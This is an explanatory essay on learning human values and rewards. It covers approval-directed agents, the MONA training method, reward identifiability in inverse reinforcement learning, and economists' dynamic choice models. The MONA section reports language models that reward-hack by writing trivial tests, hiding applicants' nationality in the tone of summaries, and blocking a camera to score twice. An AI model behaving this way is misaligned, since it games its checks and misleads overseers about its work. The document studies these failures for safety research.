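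If we define Ruth's values as whatever she would endorse, she can never endorse the wrong thing. Yet Christiano himself worries that an overseer might rate some actions highly because the overseer does not understand them. That worry makes sense only if something other than the rating makes an action good or bad. A more cautious supporter can hold that predicted endorsement is a good enough guide to action and leave open what values are.

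### Does a good predictor have to represent values?

Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to infer "desired outcomes" as a hidden factor behind what people do. A goal combined with a model of the world is often the simplest description of someone's behaviour, so a learner with limited data has reason to infer the goal. An enormous table of situations and ratings would predict equally well without inferring goals, but nobody could collect the data to fill it in.

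Even a predictor that represents Ruth's values does not identify them, because it could store them with every sign flipped and still make the same forecasts, as in the reversed account of the tempted dieter. This makes no difference to an approval-directed assistant, which uses only the forecasts. It would matter if a developer extracted the stored values and built another system to maximise them, because that system might work against everything Ruth wants.

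Christiano is more concerned about goals that the agent itself might acquire. To predict a rating, the agent must make decisions, such as which calculations to run, and it might make them in pursuit of some internal goal. He suggests that the agent could also choose these internal steps by predicted approval, down to the level where a program simply carries out its next instruction. He thinks the most important open question about the proposal is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way.

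### The limits of the overseer

Christiano himself says that the weaker of an approval-directed agent and its overseer limits the quality of the agent's decisions, because the agent acts only on what looks good to both. An approval-directed chess program would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

Some of his remedies make the overseer more capable without any help from AI. The imagined overseer can think for a very long time and can judge smaller decisions. In chess, they could rate each choice about which line of play to explore next, rather than the final move. Billions of well-judged small choices might produce far better chess than the overseer could play.

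The most ambitious remedy is to have AI systems assist the overseer. An approval-directed agent advises a person, the two of them judge the actions of a more capable agent, and that agent then helps judge its successor. Christiano thinks the people involved need only stay fairly close to the AI in ability. They could, for example, take a few days to evaluate a decision the AI made in a few seconds.

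This can work only if each overseer is willing to hand over to a better one and can recognise a real improvement. A team that judged badly could pass its mistakes on to every later team, and people outside the process might be unable to catch them.

Byrnes likes the idea of approval-directed agents but does not think this remedy would work. The "IDA" in his title stands for iterated distillation and amplification, the method Christiano later developed for building such agents. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and has to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A learned imitation of today's human supervisor could not rate this plan, because the supervisor would not know what the phrase means.

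Byrnes thinks people sometimes work in a similar way. Someone who takes pride in being honest may have picked up that pride from a person they admire, and would be appalled at the idea of lying to win that person's approval. He takes this as evidence that approval-directed motives are compatible with general intelligence, but says he does not know how to turn it into a plan for safe AI.

### Experiments with an overseer's foresight

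Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which draws on Christiano's proposal. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent credit for everything that follows from an action, so the agent can learn a long plan that ends in a high score even if nobody understands the plan. Such plans can include reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the agent's designers would reject.

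MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the step looks for the future. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the step leads to. If r is the immediate reward and A is the approval, the agent learns to choose, in each situation s, the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The agent can still act with foresight, but its training rewards only the foresight that the overseer supplies. Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used a language model, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step affected training on the first step.

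In one setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

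The other language-model setting was a made-up loan scheme in which an applicant's nationality always matched the rewarded decision and their cash flow matched it 70% of the time. The designers wanted decisions that ignored nationality. The model first summarised each application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above 0.4 because it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored close to 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality had little effect on its decisions.

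In these two settings, training on foresight gave better results than training on outcomes, but only because the measure of outcomes was faulty. With a perfect measure, MONA would probably do worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In their second game, it played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn that move, because its overseer would not have approved of it.

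MONA can still do better than copying an expert. If the approval for each step equals the total reward the expert would go on to collect from there, the agent picks the best next step assuming the expert will take over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that does this in every situation collects at least as much reward as the expert.

The method does not stop an agent from winning undeserved approval in a single step, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can usually detect and correct misbehaviour. *MONA three month later* notes that ordinary training from human feedback is already similar, since people typically rate a chatbot's answers one at a time.

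### Can the overseer look at results?

Christiano would let the imagined overseer use powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight. MONA's results suggest that some of this help is risky. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the outcome as the approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy took nationality into account without being told what it was. Reward hacking returned because approval again depended on outcomes.

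A very good forecaster could cause the same problem. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hint about nationality and predict a high score without ever mentioning that the designers would object. In a blog post on the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah list prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval, but the team's later update rules out any market that works as a highly accurate simulator of the future. Strengthening the overseer raises the limit on what the agent can achieve, but can also give the agent credit for plans the overseer does not understand.

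A further difficulty is that a real system would have to learn what the overseer approves of. In the third MONA setting, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved perfectly. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this ideal approval with a learned version. One model predicted the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, another the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two.

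| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team released, and the third from Heath's own experiments. The agent trained with learned approval never cheated, but it seldom completed the task. Heath warns that an agent that fails at almost everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating may not mean that the approval signal was safe. He also trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of his results come from single runs. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task or to block the camera.

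## When is it harmless that many reward functions fit the data?

An approval-directed agent acts on forecasts of approval, so it never has to choose among the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour. A system built around an inferred reward function may not have to choose either, because different reward functions often lead to the same actions. Suppose the problem of the unknown planner is solved, and we know exactly how Ruth turns her values into choices. Her choices would still fit many reward functions. Some differences between those functions would never matter, but others would matter as soon as her circumstances changed.

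### Matching the data to the use

At breakfast Ruth can order fruit, nuts or chips, and she always orders fruit. If she picks the option with the highest reward, her choices rule out every reward function that ranks nuts or chips first, but they don't show which of those two she prefers. This gap is harmless if an AI assistant only has to send her favourite, but it matters if the shop has no fruit and the assistant must choose between nuts and chips.

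Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this observation into a general test. They sort all possible reward functions into groups in two ways. Reward functions belong to the same data group if they would produce identical data, however much of it an observer collected. They belong to the same use group if a system would get the same result from each of them, such as the same best policy. The data suffice for the use if every data group lies inside a single use group. If f(R) is the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) is the result that a system would compute from it, then for every pair of reward functions:

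if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂)

All the reward functions on which Ruth likes fruit best fit the data equally well. When the shop has fruit, they all lead the assistant to send it. When fruit sells out, some lead it to send nuts and others chips, so the data are no longer enough to decide what to send. Data from even one breakfast without fruit would help more than data from a thousand more breakfasts with fruit on offer, which would not help at all.

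A developer whose data pass this test can serve Ruth as well as one who has recovered her values, but only for the use the test covered. Whether ambiguity is harmless depends on the use, because a reward function that works for one purpose may fail for another.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known way to change rewards without changing behaviour in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In potential shaping, each state s gets an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential. The reward for each step then goes up by the discounted potential of the state where the step ends and down by the potential of the state where it starts:

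R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, the weight given to the next step's reward. Along any route, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the starting state's potential remains, and all routes from that state share it, so their ranking stays the same.

Suppose Ruth is walking home and reaches a fork, A. The left path runs through a park to a bridge, B, and the right path runs along a road to an underpass, C. From B or C she goes straight home, where the walk ends. She enjoys the park, so her true reward is 1 for going left and 0 for everything else. The discount factor is 0.9.

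If the bridge has a potential of −10 and every other place has a potential of 0, the left path scores 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, and the last stretch from the bridge scores 0 − (−10) = 10. Going left is still worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 in total, and going right is still worth 0.

The shaped rewards describe Ruth very differently. They imply that she hates the park and puts up with it because she loves the last stretch from the bridge. An app that recommends her route home can use either set of rewards, because both score the left path one point higher than the right.

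### What choices and comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions would still fit after unlimited data of each common kind. If Ruth plans perfectly, her choices show only which actions are best in each state. Any reward function that makes those same actions best will fit, so she might prefer the left path by 1 point or by 1,000.

Noisily rational choices are more informative, because their frequencies show how much better one action is than another. If Ruth follows the same logistic rule that the Bradley-Terry model uses, she goes left 73% of the time when left is better by one point. Skalse and colleagues prove that her policy then determines her reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. The other, which can be called redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average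 reward.

Comparisons can reveal even more if people can compare stretches of behaviour of any length, with Bradley-Terry noise of a known strength. An observer can ask them to compare a single step with no steps, which has a total reward of 0. If the noise scale is 1 and they prefer the step 73% of the time, its reward is 1. Repeating this for every step determines the whole reward function, except the rewards for steps that cannot happen.

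Real comparisons are seldom so flexible. If people compare only complete sequences, their choices again can't rule out some potential shaping. Chatbot training usually restricts the comparisons further, to two answers to the same request. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one request then changes none of the predicted choices. This is harmless when the chatbot only has to pick the best answer to the request it receives. If it could influence what people ask next, those arbitrary numbers would affect which conversations it steered towards.

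Removing the noise makes comparisons less informative. Suppose Ruth always prefers fruit to nuts and nuts to chips. Her rewards could be 1, 0.9 and 0, or 1, 0.1 and 0. An assistant choosing between nuts for certain and an even chance of fruit or chips should choose the nuts in the first case and take the chance in the second. With Bradley-Terry noise, Ruth would pick fruit over nuts 52% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, so we could tell the cases apart by how often she picked fruit.

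| Unlimited data | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of a perfect planner | Any change that keeps the best actions best | Yes |
| Choices of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards for steps that cannot happen | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps that nobody can reach | Yes |
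| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except which rewards are larger and which are zero | Not always |

Most of the ambiguity is therefore harmless if the system will act in the environment where the data came from. The results still depend on the assumed planner. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the precise form of the noise.

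### When the environment changes

Roadworks have rerouted the paths near Ruth's fork, so the left path now leads to the underpass and the right path to the bridge. She still enjoys the park, so she should still go left. An app that stored the shaped rewards by state and action still has −8 for the left path, 0 for the right path and 10 for the last stretch from the bridge. It now calculates a value of −8 for going left and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going right, so it sends her along the road.

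Potential shaping did not cause the problem. Its formula gives each step a reward that depends on where the step ends, so an app that had kept the formula would have recalculated the rewards. Going left to the underpass would score 1, because the fork and the underpass both have zero potential. Going right to the bridge would score −9, which the 10 for the last stretch would offset.

| Rewards used | Left before | Right before | Left after | Right after |
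|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped, stored by state and action | 1 | 0 | −8 | 9 |
| Shaped, stored by state, action and next state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The app went wrong because its reward of −8 for the left path included a penalty for arriving at the bridge, and it kept that penalty after the path stopped leading there. When an action can have several results, a reward stored by state and action is an average over those results, weighted by their probabilities, so it goes out of date if the probabilities change.

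Storing a reward for each possible result would avoid this error, but the old data may not reveal those rewards. Before the roadworks, nobody could take the left path to the underpass. Ruth's behaviour therefore fits any reward for that step, whether 1 or −50, and the app's recommendation would depend on how its designers chose that reward.

Changing how often each result occurs causes similar trouble, even when every result has occurred before. Suppose a gate on the left path used to send walkers to the bridge half the time and to the underpass otherwise, and Ruth could not see from the fork where it would send her. Her choices would depend only on the average reward for going left. An average of 1 could mean a reward of 1 either way, or 101 for reaching the bridge and −99 for reaching the underpass. If the gate then jams and sends everyone to the underpass, Ruth should still go left under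 the first reward function but not under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen after any change, however small, in the probabilities of an action's results. For any score, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that score in the new environment. As with the bound on regret from Everitt and colleagues, the proof includes reward functions that nobody would take seriously. A tiny change in the probabilities can change the score a lot only if some rewards are enormous. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the probabilities shift by one percentage point, two reward functions that gave an action the same average reward before the shift can differ by at most 0.04 after it. The theorem is more worrying for large changes, or for results that have never occurred.

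If we assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, we rule out redistribution, but we do not make transfer safe. In an environment without chance, each action has only one result, so rewards of this kind can still include any potential shaping. The −8 for Ruth's left path is an example.

### Watching people in several environments

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much a single noisily rational policy leaves open when rewards depend on the state and action. With 20 states and five actions there are 100 rewards to find. The probabilities of the five actions in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only four independent numbers per state, or 80 in all. The remaining 20 are free, one for each state. Writing v(s) for the free number in state s and λ for the strength of the noise, every reward function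 that fits has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the possible next states)

The free number v(s) stands for the total the person expects to collect from state s onwards. Behaviour alone does not show how much of an action's appeal comes from the action itself and how much from where it leads. Setting every v(s) to zero gives the logarithmic reward from Rawat and Rust's counterexample.

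Watching her in a second environment can separate these two parts. Let x be how much more Ruth enjoys the left path than the right, and y how much more she enjoys the last stretch from the bridge than from the underpass. Before the roadworks she goes left 73% of the time, so going left has a lead of one point:

x + 0.9y = 1

The true rewards (x = 1, y = 0) satisfy this equation, and so do the shaped ones (x = −8, y = 10). After the roadworks the last stretches change places. If she still goes left 73% of the time, then

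x − 0.9y = 1

Only x = 1 and y = 0 satisfy both equations. With the shaped rewards, going left would have been 17 points behind, and she would almost never have done it.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two people share a reward function but face sufficiently different environments, or discount the future at sufficiently different rates, their policies together determine the reward function up to a constant, which has no effect on behaviour in their setting. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) restate "sufficiently different" as a condition that a computer can easily check by counting the independent equations. All 100 of the random pairs of environments they generated, with 18 states and five actions, met the condition.

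Rolland and colleagues show that a reward function stays ambiguous, however many people an observer watches, whenever part of the situation changes regardless of what anyone does. Examples are the weather and, for a small investor, the stock market. Ruth may be happier on sunny days, but she cannot change the weather, so adding a bonus for sunny days to her reward function would not affect her choices. An assistant that cannot change the weather either can ignore this ambiguity. The ambiguity would matter for a system that could control something Ruth cannot, because her choices might never have revealed how she wanted it to turn out.

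An observer can also predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward function. Rolland and colleagues prove that the existing data suffice for this exactly when watching the person in the new environment would rule out no more reward functions. In their test on a grid where wind pushes the agent around, the rewards remained ambiguous no matter how many agents they observed. But after they had observed four agents, each under a different wind pattern, any reward function that fit the data gave the best policy for other wind patterns too. In a model of a firm's investments, watching firms under two low levels of economic volatility was enough to predict their behaviour at a level at least fifteen times as high, even though the rewards again remained ambiguous.

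With limited data, observing two environments helps little if they differ only slightly. Suppose the roadworks add only a 1% chance that each path leads to the other's usual destination. The second equation becomes x + 0.882y = 1, which is almost the same as the first. An error of 0.1 in one of the estimated leads would shift the estimate of y by 5.6, compared with about 0.06 when the destinations swap completely. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that conditions sufficient for transfer when people's policies are known perfectly do not guarantee it with finite data. Its guarantees cover transfer to any environment after observing two sufficiently different ones, but only to slightly changed environments after observing one.

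All these results assume that the reward function stays the same while the environment changes. With people, the observer has to decide what counts as the same reward function. If Ruth starts taking the right path after the roadworks, perhaps she wanted the bridge all along, or perhaps months of construction noise have put her off the park.

### Choosing what to observe and what to assume

If new environments narrow the set of reward functions that fit the data, they are worth choosing carefully. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that an observer who can place a person in any environment needs only a few environments to remove the ambiguity that comes from watching the person in just one.

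Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer with a fixed list of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. Their method estimates which parts of the reward function are still uncertain and requests the next demonstration where it would reveal the most about those parts. They prove that regret in every listed environment shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. For an environment outside the list, part of the regret may never shrink, because some of the rewards that matter there may have no effect on behaviour in any listed environment.

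In one test, simulated experts moved through 100 mazes with rewards at three goals. With 20 demonstrations, the method did as well as an observer who cycled through the mazes and saw 100 demonstrations. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If an expert wanders aimlessly around such a maze, this shows that no reachable place is better than any other, which a solvable maze might not show.

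Villin and colleagues also trained systems on 100 demonstrations from sets of ten random environments and measured their worst regret across 1,000 new ones. For sets whose environments differed to varying degrees, the worst regret was 0.13 when the method chose which environment to observe and 0.20 when the observer cycled through them. A reward function learned in only one environment had a worst regret of 0.24, while a system that copied the expert's behaviour there had 0.20. In this test, inferring rewards transferred better than imitation only when the demonstrations came from several environments, although it is supposed to transfer better in general. The experts were simulated to match the assumed planner, and the version with the lowest regret skipped the preliminary round of observations that the proof requires.

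Researchers who cannot observe more environments often choose one reward function from the identified set by assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) do this by fixing the average reward in each state in advance. In Ruth's case, assuming that both last stretches are worth 0 would select the right reward function, but assuming that the stretch from the bridge is worth 10 would select the shaped one. Hao and colleagues then estimate the reward function and the policy for the new environment together, which makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the old data than estimating the rewards first and planning afterwards. They prove limits on the resulting regret and test the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment. The limits apply to the reward function that the assumption selects, so they do not guarantee low regret under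 the true one if the assumption is wrong.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar assumption but address situations that a person has never been in. If a city closes a train line, its planners want to know how commuters with different priorities will reroute, though each commuter has used only a few lines. Tran and colleagues assume that everyone's choices combine a small number of shared patterns, so data about some commuters can fill gaps in the data about others. This part of their assumption can be tested because it concerns observed choices. The assumption that fixes each person's average reward cannot be tested in the same way, because reward functions that violate it can fit the same choices.

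Another option is to prefer simple reward functions. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which could mean that it likes B or that it dislikes A. For rewards that can vary over time, they show how to find the explanation in which the rewards change least often. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to simplicity is weaker here, because a known planner rules out their degenerate pairs. But people's priorities may change more often than they do in the simplest explanation. Shehab and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to choose among the reward functions that fit the data.

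### Recommending routes

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) shows how useful a learned reward function can be when the task is narrow. The paper describes a road network with hundreds of millions of states, and Rawat and Rust report that the learned reward function had 360 million parameters. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers developed a method that combines two kinds of planner. One always picks the single best route and needs little compute, while the other allows for noisy choices but needs much more. An adjustable planning horizon sets the balance between them.

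The paper's stated aim is to learn people's "latent preferences", but the improvement it reports is in route quality. Routes can improve even if the 360 million numbers don't describe what drivers care about. Suppose drivers avoid a certain street. They may dislike the street itself or the slow junction at its end. If everyone who takes the street has to pass through the junction, a reward function can put the penalty in either place and recommend the same routes. The difference is harmless for an app that suggests routes on roads much like those in its data.

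The reason drivers avoid the street would matter to a city deciding whether to rebuild the junction. If they dislike the junction, rebuilding it should bring traffic back, but if they dislike the street itself, they will probably go on avoiding it. The trips recorded before the work fit both explanations.

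## What can economists predict with models they cannot identify?

Economists have dealt with questions like the one about the rebuilt junction since the 1940s, when governments ask them how people will respond to a tax or subsidy that nobody has tried. Some economists find patterns in past behaviour and extend them, which they call reduced-form work. Others do structural work, estimating what people want and then calculating how they would respond. This choice resembles the one between predicting endorsement and recovering values, and economists have worked out in some detail what they can predict without knowing people's preferences.

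### How much a decision needs

In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak argued that researchers should start from the decision they want to inform and estimate only what it requires. Often it requires some combination of a model's parameters rather than each one separately. Suppose a grocer finds that raising the price of fruit by a dollar loses 10 sales a day. Some of the lost customers eat less fruit, and others buy it at another market. To set a price, the grocer needs only the total, but a health official would want to know how many of the lost sales came from people eating less fruit.

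The total is reliable only while conditions stay the same. If the market closes, customers have nowhere else to buy fruit, and the same price rise will reduce sales by less. The grocer could predict the new figure only if he knew the split.

Robert Lucas made a related criticism in 1976. Economic forecasters were using past patterns to advise governments on new policies, but people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they allow for it in wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas's argument persuaded many economists to model people's preferences and expectations, since preferences seemed less likely to change when policy changed.

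Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so economists could not use past changes to predict the effect of lowering it. A team estimated what Danes want from their cars and simulated the market under different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. A forecast like this needs assumptions about people's preferences, because those preferences cannot be worked out from choices alone.

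### Counting payoffs

Structural economists often use dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, someone repeatedly chooses among a few actions, and each choice affects the situations they will face later. They plan ahead for rewards, which economists call payoffs, but their choices also depend on influences the researcher cannot see, so they look noisily rational.

These models have the same identification problem that Cao and colleagues found in inverse reinforcement learning. With A actions and X states, there are AX payoffs but only (A − 1)X independent choice probabilities, so one payoff per state remains free. John Rust showed in 1994 that the data do not determine the payoffs, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 how much the data leave undetermined.

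Researchers add assumptions to get a single set of payoffs, for example by setting the payoff of one action to zero in every state. The model then fits the observed choices perfectly whether or not the assumptions are true. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) asked which predictions depend on the assumptions and which would be the same under any others.

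### A subsidy for new firms

In their main example, a firm decides in each period whether to be active in a market. Demand can be high, medium or low, and the firm may or may not have been active in the previous period, which makes six states. With two actions in each state, there are twelve payoffs but only six independent choice probabilities.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that a firm outside the market earns nothing and that the researcher can calculate trading profits from prices and sales. Three amounts remain unknown: the cost of entering, the fixed cost of each period the firm stays, and the scrap value it receives for its equipment when it leaves. None of them varies with demand. Even with these assumptions, the researcher must fix one of the three amounts before the firm's choices can reveal the other two. Because data on costs and scrap values are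 extremely rare, researchers usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

| | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost per period | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |

All three models reproduce the firm's choices exactly, although one implies that firms receive money for entering and another implies that entry costs more than twelve times its true amount.

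The models fit equally well because they differ only in payments that don't affect the firm's decisions. Suppose a bank lends the firm 9.5 when it enters, charges it 0.5 for each further period it stays, and collects 10 when it leaves. The firm values next period's money at 95% of today's, so the loan is worth exactly nothing to it. Adding this loan to the true model gives the model with no scrap value. Adding a deposit instead gives the model with no fixed cost. The firm pays in 104.5 on entry, receives 5.5 for each further period, and gets 110 back when it leaves. Both changes are examples of potential shaping.

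Suppose the government wants more firms to enter. It could pay each new firm a fixed 0.9 or cut the cost of entry by 10%. These are the same subsidy, because the true cost of entry is 9. The table shows what each model predicts for an inactive firm when demand is low. The gain is the increase in the total payoff the firm expects from then on.

| | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
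|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entry without a subsidy | 72.99% | 72.99% | 72.99% |
| Chance of entry with a fixed 0.9 | 80.33% | 80.33% | 80.33% |
| Firm's gain from a fixed 0.9 | 5.539 | 5.539 | 5.539 |
| What a 10% cut is worth on entry | 0.9 | −0.05 | 11.35 |
| Chance of entry with a 10% cut | 80.33% | 72.53% | 99.81% |
| Firm's gain from a 10% cut | 5.539 | −0.295 | 89.756 |

The models give the same predictions for the fixed payment because it leaves the imaginary loan or deposit unchanged, but different ones for the percentage cut because it applies to the loan or deposit as well as to the true cost. In the model with no scrap value, entering brings in 0.5, so a 10% cut takes away 0.05 and the subsidy becomes a small tax. In the model with no fixed cost, the cut is worth 11.35. A firm could then enter for 102.15 and collect 120 for its equipment one period later, so this model predicts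 that firms will enter and leave the market constantly. It predicts that an active firm facing medium demand has a 0.44% chance of staying, while the true figure is 69.59%.

Testing the models on more data from the market as it was would not have revealed the problem, because all three would have passed every test.

### Which changes are safe to predict

Temperature scales have a similar property. To raise a room's temperature by a given number of degrees, we need to know the size of a degree, but to raise it by 10%, we need to know where the scale puts zero. A room at 20°C would go to 22°C, but the same room measured as 68°F would go to 74.8°F, or nearly 24°C.

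Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that very few changes to payoffs have predictable effects in every environment. Researchers can always predict the effects of adding amounts specified in advance, multiplying every payoff by the same number, or raising every payoff by the same amount. For any other change, they have to check whether the way actions lead to later states removes the ambiguity.

These models can also predict choices after an option is removed, provided that the remaining actions have the same effects as before. If Ruth is noisily rational, her past orders are enough to predict what she would buy if the shop stopped selling chips. Predicting choices after an option is added is much harder. Her orders are not enough to predict how often she would choose a new snack unless its payoff is a known weighted average of existing products' payoffs and its later effects combine theirs in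 the same way.

Predictions can also be wrong when researchers give one group the payoffs of another to estimate how much of a gap between the groups comes from different costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added a second market with a true entry cost of 6 and asked what would happen if firms in the first market faced that cost instead of 9. When demand is low, the true chance of entry rises from 72.99% to 91.44%. The model with no scrap value predicts 81.74%, and the one with no fixed cost predicts 100% after rounding.

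Changes in the environment usually make predictions unreliable too, as the roadworks near Ruth's fork did. But if high, medium and low demand become equally likely in the next period, all three models predict that an inactive firm will enter 86.97% of the time. Their predictions match because the researcher knows the trading profit at each level of demand, and the unknown costs do not vary with demand. The second condition is an assumption, and the prediction could fail if it were wrong.

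### Crops and fertiliser

The firm was a numerical example, so its true payoffs were known. To see whether the same problem arises in practice, Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied how American landowners decide each year whether to plant crops. They started from an earlier model by Paul Scott, which assumed that leaving a field without crops has no switching cost, and compared it with a version that replaced this assumption with data on farmland sale prices. A sale price is evidence of the total an owner expects to earn from the land, which economists cannot infer from choices alone.

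The two versions predicted the same long-run increase in cropland if crops became more profitable. Both gave an elasticity of 0.57, meaning that a 10% rise in returns would increase cropland by roughly 5.7%. Returns are a part of the payoff that the data do identify.

The two versions gave opposite predictions for a tax on fertiliser. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover, so the farmer needs less fertiliser afterwards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues therefore represented the tax as an added cost of replanting without a break, set at a tenth of what a fallow year saves. Scott's version predicted that the tax would increase cropland by 32%, while the version with land prices predicted a decrease.

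The estimated costs explain the difference. In Scott's version, planting costs an average of $722 an acre if the field had crops the year before and $2,584 after a fallow year. The fallow year appears to make planting more expensive, so a tax based on the benefits of leaving land fallow turns into a subsidy. With land prices, the figures are $1,229 and $1,119, so a fallow year slightly lowers the cost of planting.

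The version with land prices is more plausible, and a statistical test rejected Scott's assumption of zero costs. But the land-price version's estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the $1,119 figure runs from $284 to $4,020), and they depend on assumptions about how land markets work. The study is better evidence that an untested assumption can reverse a forecast than it is evidence about fertiliser taxes.

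### Predicting behaviour and measuring welfare

A correct forecast of what people will do may not show whether they will be better off. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying behaviour under a change is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the change's effect on welfare, which they define as the total payoff someone can expect from now on.

Suppose Ruth picks fruit over chips 73% of the time, which puts fruit one point ahead. The scores could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100. If something doubled every score, fruit would be two points ahead in either case, and she would choose it 88% of the time. We can predict her behaviour without knowing which pair is right. But the change would be worth 100 points more to her if the second pair is right, because fruit's score would rise from 101 to 202 rather than from 1 to 2.

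The firm example is a dynamic version of the same problem. If every cost and income in the true model rose by 10%, the three models' predictions of what the firm would do would still match. But for a firm already in the market, the model with no scrap value would understate the gain by 1, and the model with no fixed cost would overstate it by 11. These errors are 10% of the imaginary loan and deposit.

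Some welfare questions do have the same answer in all three models. A fixed payment of 0.9 is worth 5.539 to the firm in each model. Entering for one period and then leaving is worth 0.5 more than staying out, since −9 + 0.95 × 10, 0.5 + 0.95 × 0 and −113.5 + 0.95 × 120 all equal 0.5.

In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove a general result of this kind for noisily rational people. Any reward function that fits someone's behaviour may give the wrong value for a policy, but its error is the same for every policy and so cancels when we compare two of them. A researcher can therefore use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of the reward. This is the trivial reward function that wrongly explained Ruth's orders before closing time. It still describes what she wants badly, but it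 correctly measures how much better one way of ordering is than another while the shop keeps its present hours. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it can also measure the effect of withdrawing an option, such as a feature of an online platform or a medical treatment.

The result holds only if the environment stays the same and the comparison discounts the future as the person does. The second condition is a problem for an assistant designed to help Ruth eat better. If the assistant gives next year's health more weight than she does in her choices, reward functions that fit her behaviour equally well can differ on which policy is better for her.

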